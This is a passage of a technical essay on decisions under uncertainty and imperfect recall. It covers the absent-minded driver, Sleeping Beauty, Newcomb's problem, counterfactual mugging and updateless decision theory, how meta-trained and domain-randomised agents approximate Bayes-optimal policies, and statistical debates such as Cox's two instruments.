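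The agreement requires randomisation. Wei Dai, in a post also titled *The Absent-Minded Driver*, points out that no rule passes the present-exit test if the driver must either always exit or always continue. A driver who always exits would gain by continuing this once, and one who always continues would gain by exiting this once.

### Counting exits or counting trips

The agreement also depends on the driver assigning probability 3/5 to being at the first exit, which comes from counting exits. The driver could count trips instead. One trip in three ends at the first exit, and on each of the others the driver is equally likely to be at either exit, so the probability of being at the first is 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 2/3. Continuing would then seem worth 5/3 and exiting 4/3, so the driver would abandon the plan.

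Philosophers know this dispute from the *Sleeping Beauty* problem. Researchers wake a person once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and the person forgets each awakening. On waking, a "halfer" gives heads a probability of 1/2, and a "thirder" gives it 1/3, because a third of awakenings follow heads. Piccione and Rubinstein describe a bet with the same structure. On each awakening, the person can accept a bet that pays $1.10 after heads and loses $1 after tails. The halfer accepts, expecting to gain $0.05 each time, but accepting twice after tails loses $2, so the halfer loses an average of $0.45 per coin toss. The thirder declines. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* by Conitzer shows more generally that when the payouts from separate awakenings add up, a thirder maximises the ex-ante total, while a halfer sometimes doesn't.

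Counting exits makes the driver value the plan at 1.6 at every exit, up from 4/3 in the bar, although nothing unexpected has happened. The value rises because trips that pass the first exit count twice in the driver's average and have better payoffs. As Aumann, Hart and Perry note in *The Forgetful Passenger* (1997), absent-mindedness can change probabilities without any new information.

Halfers can also keep to the plan if they reason differently about what they control. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) discusses two combinations of belief and choice. The thirder follows *causal decision theory* and considers only what this one action will cause. The halfer follows *evidential decision theory* and treats a choice as evidence that they make the same choice at every indistinguishable point, past or future. Every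 trip includes an exit, so the halfer's expected payoff at an exit is J(p), and the best choice is again p = 2/3.

### Plans that pass the test and are still poor

Every ex-ante optimal plan passes both tests, but so do some worse plans. Tewolde and colleagues give an example in which an agent chooses left, centre or right. After left, it faces the same choice again without remembering the first. It then chooses X or Y without knowing how it got there. It earns 5 for left, then right, then X; 1 for right, then Y; and nothing otherwise.

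| Plan | Ex-ante value | Passes the causal test | Passes the evidential test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre, then X | 0 | Yes | No |
| Right, then Y | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Left or right with equal probability, then X | 1.25 | Yes | Yes |

An agent that plans to choose centre can't gain by choosing left or right just once, because the payoff of 5 requires both. The evidential test rejects this plan because it lets the agent change its rule at both points together. But neither test lets the agent change both its rule for left and right and its choice of X or Y at the same time. The "safe, safe" policy for the machine problem survived for a similar reason when a win and a safe payout looked alike.

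In some problems, the conditional standard rules out every plan that is inferior ex ante. *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (2025) proves that the two standards allow the same outcomes in a model where one bargainer loses track of time.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that finding the ex-ante optimum is NP-hard in general. A plan passes the causal test exactly when no small change improves it to a first approximation, so gradient methods can find plans that approximately pass. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares methods on 61 problems, including some about testing AI agents in simulations that they can't distinguish from deployment. A commercial solver that guarantees the optimum failed on all but tiny problems. Regret matching, a method from software for solving games, was usually far faster than gradient descent at finding plans that pass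 the test, and the values of its plans were at least as high.

### Predictions as copies of the agent

An agent that can't tell whether it is in a simulation has much in common with the absent-minded driver. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) uses this similarity to analyse problems in which someone predicts the agent's actions.

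The main example is Newcomb's problem. An agent can take an opaque box alone or take it together with a transparent box containing $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box. Causal decision theory normally recommends taking both boxes, since the choice can't change what is in them. But suppose the predictor works by simulating the agent. An agent that thinks it is equally likely to be the simulation or the real agent expects taking only the opaque box to be worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500 more than taking both.

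The same reasoning works with less reliable predictors. Suppose the predictor simulates the agent half the time and otherwise fills the box at random, so that it is right 75% of the time. The ex-ante expected value is $750,000 for taking one box and $251,000 for taking both. Counting decisions as the thirder does, the agent believes with probability 1/3 that it is in a simulation, so it expects to gain about $332,667 by taking one box rather than both. Multiplying this gain by the expected number of decisions, 1.5, gives the ex-ante difference of $499,000.

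Cooper and colleagues then ask how far this approach extends. They use a function F to map the probabilities in the agent's policy to those in the predictor's. If F leaves the probabilities unchanged, the predictor is in effect an exact copy of the agent, and every ex-ante optimal policy passes the causal test. This remains true if F is differentiable everywhere, because the causal test considers only small changes to the agent's policy, and the agent can find beliefs about being part of the prediction that correctly describe the effect of those changes.

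The approach can fail if F has jumps. Suppose the predictor fills the opaque box only if the agent takes one box with probability at least 1/2. The best policy is then to take one box with probability exactly 1/2. The agent will be willing to randomise only if it expects the same payoff from both actions. Beliefs that make the expected payoffs equal when the transparent box holds $1,000 won't make them equal when it holds $2,000, but the agent's beliefs about where it is shouldn't depend on that amount. Cooper and colleagues prove that in some problems with jumps, no reasonable theory of such beliefs supports the ex-ante optimum.

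### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* concerns a prediction about what the agent would do in a situation that never arises. An honest and reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid after tails.

Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, while refusing has an expected value of $0. After tails, paying loses $100. The agent has the correct posterior and has forgotten nothing. Paying is optimal ex ante but not conditional on tails, because the action planned for tails also determines the reward after heads, as when the dealer read the gambler's rule beforehand.

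If the predictor simulates the agent to see whether it would pay, an agent that hears the request may be in a simulation run after the coin landed heads. Given that uncertainty, it expects paying to be worth $4,950, the same as before the coin toss. This argument is harder to make if the predictor doesn't use a simulation. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent might identify with anything sure to act as it does, simulated or not. But an agent that is certain it is real and that the coin landed tails has no causal reason to pay.

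### Updateless decision theory

Wei Dai's *updateless decision theory* recommends paying. It first appeared in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which asks what output a decision algorithm should produce from its memories and sensory data. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out a version in which the algorithm scores every possible mapping f from inputs to outputs before considering its actual input:

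$$EU(f)=\sum_E M(f,E)\,U(E)$$

Here U(E) is the utility of a possible course of events E, and M(f, E) is the probability of E if the algorithm implements the mapping f. The algorithm finds the best mapping, f\*, and returns f\*(X) when it receives input X. The input determines which action f\* gives but doesn't change the probabilities used to choose f\*.

In the mugging, the best mapping is to pay when asked. In the driver's problem, it is to continue with probability 2/3, which can be found without calculating the probability of being at the first exit. A comment on Wei Dai's post about the driver calls this approach unsatisfying as an account of what the driver should believe.

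The case for updating is that an agent should choose the action with the best consequences given what it knows. Wolfgang Schwarz makes this argument in *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critique of a related theory. If Newcomb's boxes are transparent, he considers it rational to take both, since this always yields $1,000 more than taking one. People disposed to take only one usually end up richer, but he thinks this shows only that the predictor rewards irrational choices. Likewise, an agent could wish it were the kind that pays the mugger and still be right to refuse.

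*Updateless Decision Theory* explains that agents following causal or evidential decision theory refuse to pay when asked, though they would have agreed before the toss. They could avoid the loss by binding themselves in advance. The article adds that an AI system in this position has a reason to modify itself, which is risky. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne argued in 2004 that if a decision rule leads to disaster only for agents who can't bind themselves, the disaster doesn't count against the rule. Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, finds that this principle has surprising implications for other debates and suggests rejecting it.

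Refusing looks worse in a symmetric version of the mugging, where the predictor asks for $100 however the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if the agent would have paid after the other result. An agent that always pays gains $9,900 every time, and one that always refuses gets nothing. An updating agent that is certain it isn't in a simulation would still refuse after either result, because its payment can't affect the prize.

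### Which prior to commit to

Even if it is right to follow the ex-ante policy, that policy depends on the prior used to choose it. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* asks where the 0.5 in the calculation comes from. A policy of paying is worthwhile ex ante only if the probability of heads is above 1/101, or about 1%. A fair coin easily meets this condition, but an agent's early guesses about the world may be much less reliable.

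Suppose a new agent thinks there is a 1/2 probability that a patron exists who would pay it $10,000 if it would burn $100 on learning that there was no patron. When it learns that there is no patron, the updateless agent burns the money, just as it would pay the mugger. But if a sensible initial probability was 1 in 10,000, the policy's expected value was about −$99. More evidence can't correct the mistake, because the plan was already to burn the money if the evidence showed that there was no patron. An agent with many bad guesses of this kind could lose a lot.

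One reply is that an updateless agent can still learn. Suppose the mugger's coin lands heads with probability either 0.5 or 0.001, and the agent finds out which before the toss. Under the best mapping, the agent pays if the coin is fair and refuses if it is biased, because paying with the biased coin has an expected value of about −$90. The agent ignores the result of the toss but uses evidence about the coin's bias exactly as a Bayesian would, because the predictor's reward depends on what the agent would do with that same coin. This reply doesn't help with the patron, whose reward depends on what the agent would do in a world without patrons.

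The agent could instead learn about the world first and commit later, from a better prior. It would still pay a mugger who tosses a fair coin after it commits, but it would ignore the patron if it had already learned that there wasn't one. It would also lose rewards from predictors who had based their decisions on what it would do under its original prior. That loss seems acceptable when the original prior was little more than a guess. But under this approach the agent should update on everything it learns before committing, and the theory has no rule for when it should stop updating and commit.

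*Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* describes paying as something like cooperation with one's past self, which it treats as separate from decision theory. The post keeps the usual recommendations, but its framing raises the question of how much an agent owes a past self that knew very little.

### Ordinary parameter uncertainty

In a standard control problem with a hidden parameter, the agent forgets nothing and its policy isn't predicted. In the machine problem, for example, the agent remembers whether it won, and θ doesn't depend on what it would have done after a different result, so updateless and updating agents act alike. The absent-minded driver and counterfactual mugging therefore give a controller with full memory no reason to ignore its posterior.

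Design choices can introduce either feature. If a state-feedback rule ignores the time as well as the past, the system may return to the same state without the agent knowing it has been there before, as with the driver's exits. If the machine's owner could read the agent's policy before setting θ, the agent would have to consider each policy's effect on θ, and a fixed prior would no longer describe the problem.

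## What agents trained on many sampled environments learn

For most systems, nobody can compute the fully adaptive policy, so engineers often train a neural network in a simulator instead. At the start of each episode, the simulator draws a new θ and keeps it fixed until the episode ends. Training adjusts the network's weights to raise its average reward over many episodes.

Roboticists call training on many sampled environments *domain randomisation*. *Remember Where You Walk* (2026), for example, varies a legged robot's mass, the friction of the ground, the strength of the motors and the delay before the robot acts. *Meta-reinforcement learning* samples tasks in the same way. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) distinguishes the two by purpose, with domain randomisation aiming for a policy that works across the whole range of systems and meta-learning aiming for one that adapts to the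 system at hand. But both can maximise the same average performance over the sampled systems, and then the learned policy depends largely on the network's memory.

The method has worked well on real robots. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) describes a vision system from 2017 that located real objects to within about 1.5 cm after training only on synthetic images with random textures, lighting and camera positions. In 2019, OpenAI trained a policy in simulation that could manipulate a real Rubik's Cube with a robot hand, widening the range of simulated conditions as the policy improved.

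### How averaging replaces Bayes' rule

As the number of episodes grows, the average reward approaches the ex-ante value J, where the prior is the simulator's distribution. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) accordingly defines the goal of domain randomisation as finding the fully adaptive policy for that distribution.

A network can learn to act on the posterior without being programmed to compute it. Suppose it plays the machine first in 1,000 episodes of the two-round machine problem, 500 with a good machine and 500 with a bad one. On average, 400 of the good machines and 100 of the bad ones pay out. If the network observes that it won, training compares the safe reward of 0.55 with the average reward from playing again in the 500 winning episodes, which is (400 × 0.8 + 100 × 0.2)/500 = 0.68. The posterior probability of a good machine is 0.8 because 400 of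 those 500 episodes have one.

If the network receives only the round number, training averages over all 1,000 episodes and can produce only a state-feedback policy, which earns at most 1.10 here. Sampling still weights each θ correctly at each state, because the weight reflects how often episodes with that θ reach the state. The first stage of Huh and Koo's portfolio method trains a network this way.

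Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, generalise the counting argument. Their simplest case is a network that predicts each observation x_t from the earlier ones, x_{<t}, and pays a penalty of −log of the probability it gave to what actually happened. The prediction with the lowest average penalty is

$$\pi^*(x_t\mid x_{<t})=\sum_\theta p(\theta\mid x_{<t})\,P(x_t\mid\theta,x_{<t})$$

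which is the Bayesian prediction. To reach it, the network must be able to represent this function, training must find the minimum, and the network's memory must start every episode in the same state. Ortega and colleagues trained a small network to predict tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. When they plotted its memory states, the states formed a grid much like that of a Bayesian who just counts heads and tails.

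The training signal matters as well as the memory. Ortega and colleagues show that a network trained to copy an expert that knows θ, rather than to maximise reward, learns Thompson sampling. In the machine problem, it would play the machine half the time in round one, 80% of the time after a win and 20% of the time after a loss. This policy earns 1.077, less than taking the safe option twice. The expert already knows which machine it has and never needs to experiment, so the network can't learn the value of information by copying it.

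### Comparisons with Bayes-optimal play

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested the theory on 14 tasks simple enough to have known solutions. Ten were prediction tasks, and four were bandit problems with two machines whose payoffs were uncertain. Each episode lasted 20 steps. For each task, the researchers trained ten LSTMs, which are recurrent networks that update an internal memory at each step, and compared them with a Bayes-optimal agent over 500 episodes.

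The researchers found the trained networks' behaviour "virtually indistinguishable" from that of the Bayes-optimal agents. They also trained a second network to translate between the trained network's memory and the Bayesian agent's state. It could recover the Bayesian agent's state from the trained network's memory, but was sometimes inaccurate in the other direction. The researchers suspect that the trained networks remember more than they need, such as the order in which heads and tails came up.

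The evidence is stronger for prediction than for exploration. The comparison in the bandit tasks used average rewards, which can be close even when two policies act quite differently. In the machine problem, for example, trying the machine first earns only 0.015 more than never trying it. The Bayesian bandit player also used Gittins indices, which are optimal for endless play with discounting but not always for 20 rounds.

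Mikulik and colleagues also trained networks without recurrent memory, which saw only a window of recent steps. Short windows greatly reduced performance. Extending the window to the whole episode brought performance close to the LSTM's in some tasks, but in others it levelled off below that.

An agent that remembers only a short window of tosses estimates the coin's bias less accurately. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, an agent that remembers 20 tosses can estimate the bias with an expected squared error of 0.0076. An agent that remembers only the last five tosses has an error of 0.024, no matter how many more it sees. A recurrent network can avoid this loss of accuracy by storing two numbers, the counts of heads and tails.

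Trained networks adapt during an episode without changes to their weights. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) uses the same theory to explain in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from its input. The theory again holds only if the network can represent the Bayesian solution and training fully converges.

### From the simulator to the real system

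Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, study what happens when the agent leaves the simulator. They assume that the real system is one of the simulated ones, and measure the *sim-to-real gap*, which is the policy's regret on the real system. The agent has full memory and follows the best policy for a uniform prior. Their results describe how its gap depends on the number of steps, H:

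| Simulated systems | Gap on the real system |
|---|---|
| A fixed number, easy to tell apart | At most about log³ H |
| A fixed number, possibly very similar | At most about √H |
| Some mistakes are irreversible | Can be proportional to H |
| Very many, with few like the real one | Can be proportional to H |

The first two results assume that the agent can get from any state to any other in bounded expected time, so it can recover from its mistakes. A robot that can break itself doesn't meet this condition.

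Most of the proof consists of finding a policy that does reasonably well on every system. When the systems are easy to tell apart, for example, the agent can test the actions that distinguish them and then follow the best policy for the system it has identified. If such a policy has regret at most C on each of M systems, then the policy with the best average reward has average regret at most C. Since regret is never negative, its regret on any one system is at most MC.

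A gap of order √H means the loss per step shrinks towards zero as episodes get longer. Chen and colleagues also show that no policy can guarantee a better rate when the systems may be very similar. They remark, without stating it as a theorem, that a memoryless policy can't achieve the √H rate in the worst case because it can't identify the system. Su and Petrik's result about steadily growing losses supports this.

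In the last row of the table, the best policy for the prior never explores. Suppose there are 405 equally likely systems and 100 steps. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives less than 0.25 in 404 of the systems and 1 in the remaining system. Trying the second action once reduces the total reward by about 0.25 on average. It has a 1 in 405 chance of revealing a way to increase it by at most 50, so the expected benefit is only about 0.12. The best policy therefore never tries the second action, and it loses half of the possible reward in the one system where that action gives 1.

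These theorems describe an ideal policy and don't show that training will find it, but experiments with robots suggest that memory helps in practice. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017) found that policies with memory performed better in varied simulations and under real dynamics. In *VIRAL* (2025), a study of humanoid robots that walk and handle objects, networks that received past observations consistently outperformed one that received only the present observation, and longer histories helped further.

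*VIRAL* also reports that training without any variation in the visual conditions reduced the success rate by 35% compared with full variation. However, the test ran in a simulator with all the variations turned on, so it mostly measures how well the policy handles variations like those in training.

### What a little memory adds in linear systems

Linear systems with quadratic costs are simple enough to calculate the benefit of memory exactly. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization*, give the example

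$$x_{t+1}=ax_t+u_t+\varepsilon_t$$

where a is either 1.1 or −1.1. A controller that sets u_t to a fixed multiple k of the current state turns the multiplier a into a + k. No k brings both 1.1 + k and −1.1 + k between −1 and 1, so the state grows without limit in at least one of the systems.

Setting u_t = −0.21x_{t−1} stabilises the system whether a is 1.1 or −1.1. Without control, the state is multiplied by a² = 1.21 over two steps for either sign of a, so the controller can counteract this growth using the state from one step earlier, without knowing the sign.

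If the noise has a variance of 1 and the cost is x² + u², the long-run costs are:

| Controller | Average cost per step |
|---|---|
| Any fixed multiple of the current state | Infinite |
| −0.21 times the previous state | 6.29 |
| −0.45 times the previous state | 3.55 |
| Knows a | 1.77 |

Among controllers that use only a multiple of the previous state, the best multiple is about −0.45. This controller never identifies the sign of a, so its cost stays twice that of a controller given the sign. A controller with full memory could infer the sign from the state's movements and eventually reduce its average cost to 1.77.

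Several papers examine whether training finds the best policy of a given form. *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2025) proves that gradient descent can find the best controller that applies one fixed gain to the current state across a sample of systems. *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (2026) analyses another algorithm for the same task. Fujinami and colleagues extend the gradient result to controllers that use a fixed number of past states. Their proof requires a starting controller whose cost is at most eight times the optimum, which they look for by training with a short memory and gradually lengthening it. It also requires the systems to be sufficiently similar, which probably excludes the example above.

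One can also choose the training distribution from data. In *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025) assume that engineers run N experiments, estimate the system and then train a controller on random systems from the region of plausible estimates. This resembles maximising ex-ante value with a posterior as the new prior, though the controller stops learning once training ends.

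They compare domain randomisation with plugging in the best estimate and with planning for the worst system in the region. In their one-dimensional example, the true multiplier is 1.05 and the estimate is 1.01. Because the cost function penalises control heavily, the plug-in controller reduces the multiplier by only 0.042, to about 1.008, so the state still grows. Training on several plausible systems helps to prevent this, since the average cost is infinite if the controller fails to stabilise even one of them.

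With enough data, the extra cost of domain randomisation provably shrinks in proportion to 1/N, the fastest rate any method can achieve, up to a constant factor. In simulations of a three-dimensional system, domain randomisation and worst-case planning both stabilised the system with fewer experiments than the plug-in controller needed. With more data, domain randomisation caught up with the plug-in controller and improved faster than worst-case planning. Its advantage over the plug-in controller when data is scarce has not been proved, and the theorem behind the 1/N rate requires more data for domain randomisation than for the plug-in controller.

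### Why a policy that is perfect in training can fail

A network may have no reason to learn to explore if it can recognise every training environment. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, give the example of a robot zookeeper looking for the otters. It can read a map, or it can look through the windows of the enclosures, and looking through the windows works 95% of the time. After enough practice it reads the map of every training zoo perfectly, so it doesn't look through the windows. In new zoos it may misread the map, and if this happens more than 5% of the time, looking through the windows is better.

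The map contains all the information the robot needs, but the robot is uncertain how to read it. Ghosh and colleagues treat the unknown rule as a hidden parameter θ, with a posterior based on the training environments, and call the resulting problem an *epistemic POMDP*. They prove that if the prior is correct, a policy's value in this problem equals its expected reward in the real environment, given the training data. Standard training maximises average reward over the training environments, so its objective leaves out the uncertainty about θ.

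In the first experiment, the agent had to name the item of clothing in a picture. It lost a point for each wrong guess but could keep guessing until it was right. When a network trained with a standard algorithm misjudged a new picture, it kept repeating the same wrong answer. Switching to random guesses after the first mistake did better on new pictures, as did trying the labels in order of likelihood. All three methods performed equally well on the training pictures.

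Suppose the agent thinks a picture shows a coat with probability 0.8 and a shirt with probability 0.2. The expected number of wrong guesses is then:

| Rule | Wrong guesses |
|---|---|
| Always say "coat" | Unlimited if it is a shirt |
| Guess at random, "coat" 80% of the time | 1.0 |
| Guess at random, "coat" 67% of the time | 0.8 |
| Say "coat", then "shirt" | 0.2 |

The third rule is the best for an agent without memory. Its probabilities are proportional to the square roots of the agent's beliefs, so the agent tries the less likely label more often than it would under the second rule. With memory, the agent can rule out a label that has failed.

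For larger problems, Ghosh and colleagues train four policies on overlapping random samples of the training environments, penalise them for disagreeing and combine them into one. They tested this method, LEEP, on four video games with 200 training levels each. On new levels, it clearly outscored PPO in three games and matched it in the fourth. With only 50 training levels of a maze game, PPO's score on new levels fell below the untrained network's during training, but LEEP's didn't. The combined policy can hedge against uncertainty, but it has no explicit memory, so it can't try options and rule out the ones that fail.

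Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Markovian*, apply a similar idea to language models. These models sometimes backtrack and correct themselves when solving problems, but standard reinforcement learning may not encourage this, because a model that has learned the right answer to every training problem gains nothing by considering alternatives. Zhang and colleagues instead train the model for expected reward under a posterior over possible environments, which rewards it for gathering information and changing its approach. In tests on synthetic and mathematical reasoning, their method outperformed standard training and used fewer tokens.

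### Training that never discovers exploration

Even with enough memory and the right objective, training can get stuck. In the machine problem, a new network might choose at random in both rounds. It then earns 1.025 on average if it plays the machine first and 1.075 if it takes the safe option first. Training therefore initially makes the network less likely to try the machine, because it hasn't yet learned to use the result.

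Suppose the network has learned to take the safe option on its second turn if it lost or took the safe option on its first. Trying the machine is then worthwhile only if the network plays again after more than 77% of wins. If it stops trying the machine before it reaches that rate, it gets no more wins from which to learn how to respond to them, and it settles on taking the safe option twice, although a better policy is available.

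To reduce this risk, Ortega and colleagues start with nearly random actions and gradually make them less random, so the network has time to learn what can follow an unpromising first move. They acknowledge that assuming training finds the best policy is "a very strong assumption". *Context Representation via Action-Free Transformer encoder-decoder for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that algorithms that learn only from their most recent interactions are prone to such local minima.

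An agent's behaviour alone doesn't show whether this has happened. Never exploring is optimal in the example with 405 systems but a mistake in the machine problem. To tell these cases apart, one has to know the best achievable value or at least find a better policy.

### Systems outside the training distribution

Training on one distribution of systems doesn't guarantee good performance on systems outside it. Suppose an agent has trained only on machines that win 80% or 20% of the time, and then meets one that wins half the time. If it has learned to act like a Bayesian, it will treat two more wins than losses as 16-to-1 evidence that the machine wins 80% of the time, and be 94% sure of it. More plays can make it confident in either wrong value. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) points out that agents trained this way act in new situations as if the uncertainty were known.

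A wider range of training systems is more likely to include the real one, but can also make systems like it rarer in training. When there are infinitely many simulated systems, the main term in Chen and colleagues' bound on the gap is inversely proportional to the probability of drawing a system close to the real one.

Engineers can use real data to choose a better range. SimOpt, a method described in *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, adjusts the distribution until simulated movements match real ones. This can correct a wrong value for friction, for example, but may not help if the simulator leaves out a relevant force. The 2025 paper by Fujinami and colleagues lists errors in the model's form as an open problem for the theory, even though robustness to them is a key explanation for why domain randomisation works in robotics.

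Training can also make agents more cautious. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* modifies meta-training to produce agents that respond to risk and act differently when they recognise that they lack knowledge. It reports success in basic decision-making experiments. Ortega and colleagues suggest adjusting how often each θ is drawn according to how well the current policy performs on it. Drawing difficult values more often makes the policy more cautious, but the policy then no longer maximises ex-ante value under the original prior.

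## Which standard to judge a deployed agent by

Making an agent more cautious usually lowers its average reward but improves its performance at the unfavourable values of θ. Whether that makes it a better agent depends on the standard it is judged by, and the people responsible for it have at least five to choose from.

| Standard | What the evaluator has to know |
|---|---|
| Expected reward averaged over the prior | The policy, how the system behaves at each θ, and a prior |
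| Posterior expected reward | The rest of the policy, the history so far, how the system behaves at each θ, and a prior |
| Expected reward or regret at each θ | The policy and how the system behaves at each θ |
| Worst case over θ | The policy, how the system behaves at each θ, and which values of θ are possible |
| Realised outcome | What happened |

The next table scores policies for the two-round machine problem. The last policy follows the fully adaptive one with probability 0.575 and otherwise plays safe.

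| Policy | Average reward | If θ = 0.8 | If θ = 0.2 | Largest regret | Chance of earning more than 1.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe both times | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.50 | 0% |
| Machine, then again only after a win (fully adaptive) | 1.115 | 1.55 | 0.68 | 0.42 | 34% |
| Machine, then safe | 1.05 | 1.35 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 50% |
| Machine both times | 1.00 | 1.60 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 34% |
| Machine, then again only after a loss | 0.935 | 1.40 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 50% |
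| Random choice between the first two | 1.109 | 1.36 | 0.86 | 0.24 | 20% |

The fully adaptive policy has the highest average reward, playing safe has the highest worst-case reward, and the random rule has the lowest worst-case regret. Comparing policies at each θ, without a prior, eliminates two other policies. Playing again only after a loss earns less than the fully adaptive policy on both good and bad machines, and trying the machine and then playing safe earns less than the random rule on both.

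By the posterior standard, playing safe both times is 0.015 below optimal at the start. Trying the machine and then playing safe regardless of the result is 0.13 below optimal after a win.

### Cox's two instruments

Statisticians have long argued about a similar choice. In David Cox's 1958 example, a coin toss decides which of two instruments a scientist uses to measure an unknown quantity θ. One instrument's readings have a variance of 1 and the other's 1,000,000. The scientist knows which instrument was used, and must choose whether to report the reliability of that instrument or an average over both. In a milder version from Duke University course notes, the accuracies are ±0.01 and ±0.05, so the average of ±0.03 is wrong for both.

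The philosopher Deborah Mayo retells the example as a joke in *67 Years of Cox's (1958) Chestnut* (2025), a post on her blog Error Statistics. A statistician tosses a coin to choose between a scale that is always right and one that is right half the time. She gets the worse scale and still claims that her method is right 75% of the time. Cox thought that what might have happened with the other instrument was "irrelevant to the interpretation of an observation" once one knows which instrument produced it.

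For an agent that maximises expected reward under a single prior, the example creates no conflict over what to do, because the best plan already weights each reading according to its instrument's accuracy. The dispute is about how to report reliability, but it also affects actions if the objective limits average errors.

Suppose a scientist has to decide whether θ is 0 or 2, and may wrongly choose 2 in at most 5% of cases when θ is 0. If the limit applies to each instrument separately, the best test detects a θ of 2 in 64% of cases with the precise instrument and 5% with the imprecise one, or 34% on average. If the limit applies only to the average, the best test has a 10% false-alarm rate with the precise instrument and never chooses 2 with the imprecise one. This raises average detection to 38%, but a scientist who knows they have the precise instrument also knows that their false-alarm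 rate is twice the limit.

Mayo reports that the statistician Erich Lehmann preferred the separate limits in science, even if average performance was worse. He allowed that the average may matter more in acceptance sampling, where a buyer inspects samples to decide which batches of goods to accept.

### Precision before and after the data

Leonard Savage drew the same distinction, without a coin toss, between the precision one can expect from an experiment beforehand and the precision it turns out to have. He did so in the lecture that opens *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (Savage, Bartlett and colleagues, 1962).

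One of his examples concerns numbers drawn at random from an interval of length 1 whose centre is unknown. The natural estimate of the centre is the midpoint between the largest and smallest numbers. With five numbers, its typical error is about 0.11. If the five numbers span 0.9, the centre must lie within 0.05 of the estimate. If they span only 0.2, the centre must lie within 0.4 of it, and the data contain no further information about where in that range it is. The figure of 0.11 is accurate for the method over repeated samples, but it is too large for the first of these samples and too small for the second.

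Berger and Wolpert (1988), in *The Likelihood Principle*, agree that after an experiment only the observed data should count as evidence. They accept averaging over possible data when planning an experiment, because nobody has seen the data yet, and when assessing a procedure for repeated use, as in quality control. Average performance can also matter because a contract or a law requires it. And they use long-run performance to test methods of inference, arguing that nobody should recommend a method that reliably performs worse than another.

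The frequentist Jerzy Neyman went further and held that one can state how a procedure performs in repeated use, but not what a single experiment reveals about a particular θ. Berger and Wolpert call this position logically viable but scientifically unappealing, since people run experiments to learn about a particular θ. Mayo takes a middle position, agreeing with Cox about the instruments but still measuring reliability by the error rates of the instrument that produced the data.

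Scholars disagree about whether this middle position is stable. Allan Birnbaum argued in 1962 that anyone who accepts Cox's conclusion and another common principle must judge evidence by the likelihood alone, meaning the probability of the observed data at each θ. Error rates would then be irrelevant to the evidence, because they depend on data that didn't occur. Mayo considers the proof circular, but Peña and Berger defend it in *A note on recent criticisms to Birnbaum's theorem* (2017).

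### Whose prior counts

The designer, the agent and the evaluator may each have a different prior. An agent that gives the machine a 0.5 probability of being good will try it, but an evaluator who puts that probability at 0.4 would call the first play a mistake.

The agent's prior is the right standard for checking whether the agent planned correctly, but a poor one for deciding whether to deploy the agent, because an agent with a badly wrong prior can still score perfectly under that prior. Whoever decides should use their own prior, including any evidence that the agent and its designer lacked. The designer's prior deserves more weight if it comes from records that others can check, such as how many earlier machines turned out to be good.

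Savage argued that good data often make such disagreements unimportant. People holding a potato may have vague and differing opinions about its weight, but after weighing it on a balance with a typical error of 1 gram, they will nearly agree, provided that their initial opinions didn't vary sharply over a range of a few grams. In the machine problem, each win multiplies the odds that the machine is good by four, and each loss divides them by four. After three more wins than losses, people who started at 50% and 40% will be at 98.5% and 97.7%.

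Savage also warned that opinions don't all converge at the same rate. Someone who started at one in a million would need ten more wins than losses to reach even odds, and someone who started at zero would stay there whatever the evidence. Convergence also requires the agent to collect evidence. If it always plays safe, it learns nothing about the machine, and people who disagreed about whether it should try the machine will go on disagreeing.

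### What a wrong prior costs

Kara and Yüksel (2018), in *Robustness to Incorrect Priors in Partially Observed Stochastic Control*, derive a limit on the loss from planning with the wrong prior. Their prior concerns the system's initial state, but one can treat θ as a part of the state that never changes. Suppose the cost at each step lies between 0 and C, and each step counts β times as much as the one before. An agent that plans with the prior p̃ when the correct prior is p then loses at most

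$$\frac{2C}{1-\beta}\sum_\theta\big|\,p(\theta)-\tilde p(\theta)\,\big|$$

Replacing p̃ with p changes the expected cost of any given policy by at most half this amount. The agent's policy may therefore cost up to that much more than the agent expected, and the best policy up to that much less than the agent thought possible. Adding the two gives the bound.

The actual loss can be far smaller than the bound. If an agent in the two-round machine problem assumes that half of all machines are good when only 40% are, the same argument limits its loss to 0.8. The agent loses 0.072, earning 1.028 instead of a possible 1.10.

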